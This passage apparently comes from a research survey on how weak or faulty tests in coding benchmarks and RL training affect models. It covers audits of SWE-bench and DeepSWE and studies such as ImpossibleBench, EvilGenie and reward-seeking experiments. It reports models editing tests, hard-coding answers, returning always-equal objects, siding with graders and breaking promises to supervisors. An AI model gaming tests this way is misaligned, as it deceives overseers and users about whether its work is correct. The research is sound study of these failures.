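DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests copied from existing projects. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts checked violated the task's requirements. Across five benchmarks, the reported share was 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts, with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

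In their method, a model reads each attempt and writes new tests for requirements the attempt may have missed. The method keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. If the attempt fails one of these tests, a second model decides whether the task required the tested behavior.

The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from how they determined whether a difference in behavior was an error. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, also behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models both classified 47 of these as wrong. A final, stricter review confirmed 12 and classified 15 of the others as unclear.

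People also find such cases hard to judge. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier audit in which researchers examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and found 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, though maintainers can also turn down a working patch for reasons such as style.

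### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject a program that works. Suppose the tests for `median` imported a helper function, `middle_index`, that wasn't mentioned in the task. Nearly every correct solution would lack that function and fail before `median` was called.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tasks whose tests check for things the issue doesn't mention. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. Another task comes from the mathematics library SymPy, whose developers fixed three problems in one update. The issue describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

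OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behavior the description didn't mention. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

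OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by models and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. These totals include both kinds of error, but weak tests were the smaller part. They were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the model-assisted review.

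Some tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests were written before the project's developers noticed that their "is not one of" operator worked like "is one of". One test applies the operator to the number 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]` and expects false, but the correct result is true because 3 is not in the list.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests for a sample of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks rejected 24% of correct programs and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. A model decided which programs were correct. The audit came from Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE and reported corresponding rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for it.

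GRPO treats a correct program that the tests reject like any other failure. If two of eight programs are correct and the tests reject one of them, the accepted one gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong programs. Tests that require unstated details can also reward memory. OpenAI found that the tests for a Django task required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and that GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

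### What both errors do to the bit

Earlier calculations treated a pass as proof that a program is correct. When tests make mistakes, part of the result is about the mistakes. Let C be whether a program is correct and R whether it passes. The information that R gives about C is

I = H(R) − H(R | C)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the result before the tests run. H(R | C) is the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew whether the program was correct, so it measures the part that comes from errors in the tests.

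If 30% of a model's programs are correct and the tests are perfect, correctness determines the result. H(R | C) is then zero, and the result gives H(0.3) = 0.88 bits of information about correctness.

Now suppose 20% of the wrong programs also pass. The pass rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and H(R) rises to H(0.44) = 0.99. Correct programs always pass, so they add nothing to H(R | C). A wrong program passes one time in five, which gives

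H(R | C) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × H(0.2) = 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.51

I = 0.99 − 0.51 = 0.48 bits

The result has become harder to predict but carries only a little over half as much information about correctness. The same formula covers tests that reject correct programs:

| Correct programs that fail | Wrong programs that pass | Bits about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.58 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.48 |
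| 20% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 24% | 8.5% | 0.33 |

The last row uses Datacurve's rates for SWE-bench Pro. Rajan's 6.9% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, not the share of wrong patches that pass. If 30% of programs are correct and all of them pass, Rajan's figure corresponds to about 3% of wrong programs passing, and the test result still carries 0.76 bits.

Tests that accept wrong programs do more damage on hard tasks. In the example where the model solves the task 30% of the time and the tests accept 20% of wrong programs, 0.3/0.44 = 68% of the passing programs are correct. If the model solved the task only 2% of the time, the share would be 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2), or 9%. GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare passes, so on such a task most of those advantages would go to wrong programs.

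The formula treats each error as random, but the same errors tend to recur with a given test suite. If no test for `median` uses an even-length list, the faulty function passes every time, and sampling more rollouts won't expose it.

### Repairing the tests

Fixes to weak tests are easiest to measure on programming contest problems, because the contests' official judges can determine which programs are correct. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to make particular wrong solutions fail. They got the expected answers from correct programs written by people, and kept a set of tests only if two of those programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

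They compared their tests with those in the TACO dataset, using programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Measure | TACO's tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passing programs that are correct | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| Passing programs that are correct, hardest problems | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| Correct programs that pass | 79.0% | 91.7% |

Both kinds of error fell. Inputs that the model wrote without a generating program scored 42.4% on the first measure, worse than TACO's. These model-written inputs tend to be small, and a correct but slow program fails only on large ones.

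Repairing tests for whole software projects is harder. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits found on SWE-bench Verified, then ran each test on the accepted reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the fix. Some of these imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation.

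Tests had to be run to establish whether they worked, because the judging model was often wrong. In the version without the check against the reference fix, the model classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Over four versions of the experiment, Rajan could check 61 of the model's judgments that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of those cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference fix and the exploit.

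Later repairs counted only if a test passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. This rule checks each test against only one correct program and one wrong one, so the test may still misjudge others. By November, Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data and had tests that met the rule for 290 of them.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. The best model wrote tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the reference fix for 59.29% of tasks. Its tests rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones, and they classified every patch correctly for just 9.21% of tasks. One test required an error message for an empty setting, although neither the issue nor the official tests called for one. The official tests determined which patches were labelled correct, so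 some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a repair method in which one model looks for ways to cheat and another blocks them. An audit of 1,968 terminal-based tasks had found 16% of them hackable. On Terminal-Bench, the method reduced the success rate of documented exploits from 50% to 39%, and that of new attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%.

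*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest manual repair effort. It reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work and that 480 of the 731 tasks were repaired or removed. Many repairs added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions had left out. To check revised instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference fix used them to write a solution, which had to pass the hidden tests. One task expected a program to list an application as "Sample", though the instructions could reasonably be read as asking for "Sample.app". Once the instructions stated the rule, all five systems the researchers tried solved the task.

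The engineers did much less about tests that accept wrong programs. They removed 33 tasks whose tests they found too weak, instead of writing new tests, and added a single check to one other task. Rajan's 23 hacked tasks out of 100 come from this repaired version. In one of them, the patch replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

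## What training on weak tests does to a model

Rajan audited tests to count the wrong programs they accept, but the audits don't show how rewarding a model for writing those programs affects it. To find out, Rajan proposed training on faulty tests and on repaired ones with the same amount of computation, then comparing the results. Zhang (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. A leaky test suite is one that some wrong programs pass.

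### Two sets of runs that differ only in their tests

MBPP has about 3 tests per task, and MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests for the reward and five used only the extra tests, with the same tasks, random seeds and settings. Zhang registered the main comparison before running it.

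To measure how often the original tests let wrong programs pass, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Of those that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones, and the figure stayed near 15% during training. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input the task didn't allow, or a time limit. So about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, close to the share that Rajan's reviewing model found in SWE-smith's training data.

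Zhang then gave the trained models 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval and scored all their answers with the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptable. The result met that standard, as did the results for two other models of about the same size.

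That standard is generous, though, because training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 1.5 points would have wiped out most of the gain, and even the top of the interval, 0.74, is more than a third of it. The experiment rules out serious damage to these models, but the weak tests may still have reduced their small gain from RL by a fair amount.

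Zhang also found a hint that training on the original tests hurt performance on particular tasks. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the models trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other group, while on 81 other tasks from MBPP the two groups were level. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was reversed for the second model.

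The weak tests inflated the training reward, which was 8.4 points higher than with the extra tests. A developer watching only the training reward would have overestimated the model.

### Why the wrong passes did not spread

If every test for `median` used an odd-length list, GRPO would reinforce the faulty function's last line, `return s[len(s)//2]`, which is wrong for even-length lists. Training on many tasks repeatedly reinforces skills that help everywhere, such as reading the task description correctly. It mostly doesn't do this for accidental lessons like the `median` line, which is useless in a task about reversing a string.

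Zhang's data fit this explanation. The check on the untrained model predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks it had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The largest source of wrong passes produced 55 wrong programs, all different, so the model hadn't converged on one trick. Untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

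The reward sometimes favored incorrect programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so those programs got all of the positive advantage. Yet the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow in 400 training steps, or in an 800-step follow-up with the other two models. For one of those models, the follow-up was too small to rule out a rise of about four percentage points.

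The runs may also have been too short for such errors to become habits. The 2,821 false passes were 8.82% of all the programs the model wrote in five runs, so it wrote about 6,400 per run. With 250 tasks and groups of eight programs, each task came up only about three times. An error that was rewarded on only one task therefore had about three chances to be reinforced, or about six in the longer runs.

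Persistent test errors can do more harm than random ones, which average out. Zhang cites Egashira and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in a checker for arithmetic answers. When the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, training stalled at a lower level or collapsed, and the outcome depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. Zhang also reports that Plesner and colleagues (2026) saw little damage when they randomly corrupted up to 15% of results.

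### Tests that no honest program can pass

An accidental pass is specific to one task, but some shortcuts, such as editing the tests, work on almost any task. It is hard to measure how often models take these shortcuts when an honest solution would also pass, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that no honest solution can pass.

ImpossibleBench takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and alters the tests to contradict the description. If a task asks for the median of a list, for example, the test `median([3,1,2]) == 2` might become `median([3,1,2]) == 3`. A second version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so that no ordinary function can satisfy both. The prompt tells the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore means that the model broke its instructions.

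GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered test. Some models edited the tests. Others returned an object that compares equal to anything, or counted how often the tests had called a function and changed the answer based on the count.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the model cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strict one, although both forbade changing the tests. On SWE-bench, letting the model hand a task back to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

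These rates are for models from 2025. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, used mostly solvable problems and added newer models in a May 2026 revision. Their 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems include nine whose tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. Three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers far more often on those nine:

| Agent | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems |
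|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that these agents mostly hard-code when an honest attempt fails. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in hacking over time across models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but the researchers point out that on a fixed set of problems, this could simply mean that the models now hack on harder tasks instead.

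In METR's tests on longer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheated at the highest rate METR had recorded for a public model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Such scores measure finished models, so they don't show whether training on weak tests caused the cheating. Finding out would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

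### Reinforcement learning on tasks that can all be hacked

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made that comparison with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They also asked whether character training, which teaches a model to follow written principles, would protect the model.

Researchers trained a model to follow a set of principles, including never gaming an evaluation. They first trained it on invented documents about the principles, then used SFT on answers that followed them, and then RL with another model as the judge. One version learned that the principles applied because its constitution assigned them, and another learned to derive them from a single underlying value.

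The researchers then ran 50 steps of RL on coding tasks that could all be hacked. Some were olympiad problems with visible tests, which the model could edit in half the cases. Others required the model to rewrite part of a software library while the original library was installed but forbidden. As a control, they trained the two character-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks and restored the test files before grading, so that editing them was useless. The table gives hack rates on the impossible version of LiveCodeBench:

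| Model | Before | After ordinary coding RL | After RL on hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% | – | 38% |
| Character-trained, assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Character-trained, rules based on a value | under 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

So character training did not prevent hacking, even though the test prompt told the models to stop and report faulty tests. The gap between 52% and 13% is weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of principles, because repeat runs of the same training varied about as much. The control makes it unlikely that coding RL in general has this effect, but it used different tasks and only one run per model.

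Mixing questions about the principles into the RL stage didn't reduce hacking in code either. But some of the effect of character training persisted outside code. On short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it expresses gratitude, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

These coding tasks come from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov used them to train two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both learned to hack, and also did so in new environments with a different structure. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learned to overwrite its tests in a coding environment, much as Wu and Tang's two models did. That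 paper compares penalties for detected hacks with inoculation prompting, and its best remedies matched the performance of training without the loophole.

### Siding with the grader

Training can also change a model in ways its hack rate doesn't show. The model may start to base its behavior on what it expects the grader, the process that scores it, to reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this looks the same as trying to help them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

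They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

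A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers mainly compare log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), which are unbounded.

They applied this to two models that another group had trained on coding tasks until the models edited their test files. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. None of the documents mentioned editing tests. Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a habit of editing files.

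They also tested four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the RL run that produced OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on more realistic programming exercises.

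A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The last column applies the log-odds formula to the two rates:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
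|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and rarely otherwise. This is strong evidence that the model changed during RL, but weak evidence about the effect of test quality, because there was only one run, with no matching run on better tests. Better tests might not prevent the change. A model that tries to please a sound grader earns the same reward as one that tries to do the task, so training can't favor the model that tries to do the task.

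### Whether hacking leads to other misbehavior

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also become less trustworthy in general. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead to others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in RL on the company's own coding environments. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehavior on prompts unlike the training tasks. They attribute this to the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task.

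Attempts to reproduce the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found some misalignment, but the amount depended on the setup. In some runs with a training penalty, the model hacked while its written reasoning described an honest solution. The researchers saw more misalignment without the penalty, when the model reasoned openly about the hack.

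Yudelson and Ivanov found no egregious misalignment in their models, and Khursheed and colleagues found it in at most 0.5% of answers after any of their training. But training on hackable tasks raised the assigned-rules model's rate of lying on a set of factual questions from 18.6% to 29.4%. Ordinary coding RL raised it to 25.2%, so most of the increase may have been unrelated to hacking. For the other character-trained model, ordinary coding RL raised lying more than the hackable tasks did.

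Differences between model families could be one reason for the disagreement. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post notes that the UK institute also saw little misalignment in gpt-oss models. Nobody has tested this by training several model families in Anthropic's production environments.

### Why weak tests mattered in some studies and not in others

How easily a model finds the shortcut doesn't explain the difference between Zhang's results and those of Khursheed and colleagues. Zhang's model didn't need to find one, because about 15% of its passing programs already failed the extra tests before training. gpt-oss-20b passed only 3% of the impossible tasks before RL, yet its hacking still spread. RL can reinforce a shortcut that turns up only occasionally, as in Countdown-Code, and a shortcut is more likely to turn up when the tests are visible or editable.

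An explanation based on whether the same shortcut works across tasks fits the results better. In Zhang's runs, wrong programs passed because of gaps in the tests for particular tasks, and the share of these wrong passes stayed flat. Editing a test file or copying the expected answers works on many tasks, so every success reinforces the same behavior. However, the experiments also differ in other ways. All the tasks in the second study could be hacked, while Zhang had marked only 77 of 250 as leaky. The second study's model, gpt-oss-20b, is more than ten times the size of Zhang's models.

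Although Khursheed and colleagues trained for only 50 steps, they sampled 320 attempts per step, or 16,000 in total, which is two and a half times as many as in one of Zhang's 400-step runs. Their model therefore had more chances to learn a shortcut, and the shortcut available to it was also more useful. Wu and Tang's models returned to rewriting their tests after about 25 steps, so a general shortcut can spread quickly. But Zhang's runs don't show what accidental passes would do in a much longer run.

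An experiment could separate these explanations by giving Zhang's model a loophole that works on every task but is rewarded no more often than the accidental passes were. If hacking then spread in the same 400 steps, the likely cause would be that the model can reuse the loophole across tasks. None of these studies made that comparison, and none repeated Zhang's experiment with a large model or on long software tasks.

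Differences between models are also unexplained. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models exploited loopholes in about 25% of cases without being prompted to, and Qwen models in under 5%. The Qwen models had also been slow to learn to hack during RL, but the researchers only speculate that the two facts are related. *Why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more on agent tasks also more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain both behaviors, but the correlation doesn't show what causes that tendency or whether weak tests strengthen it.
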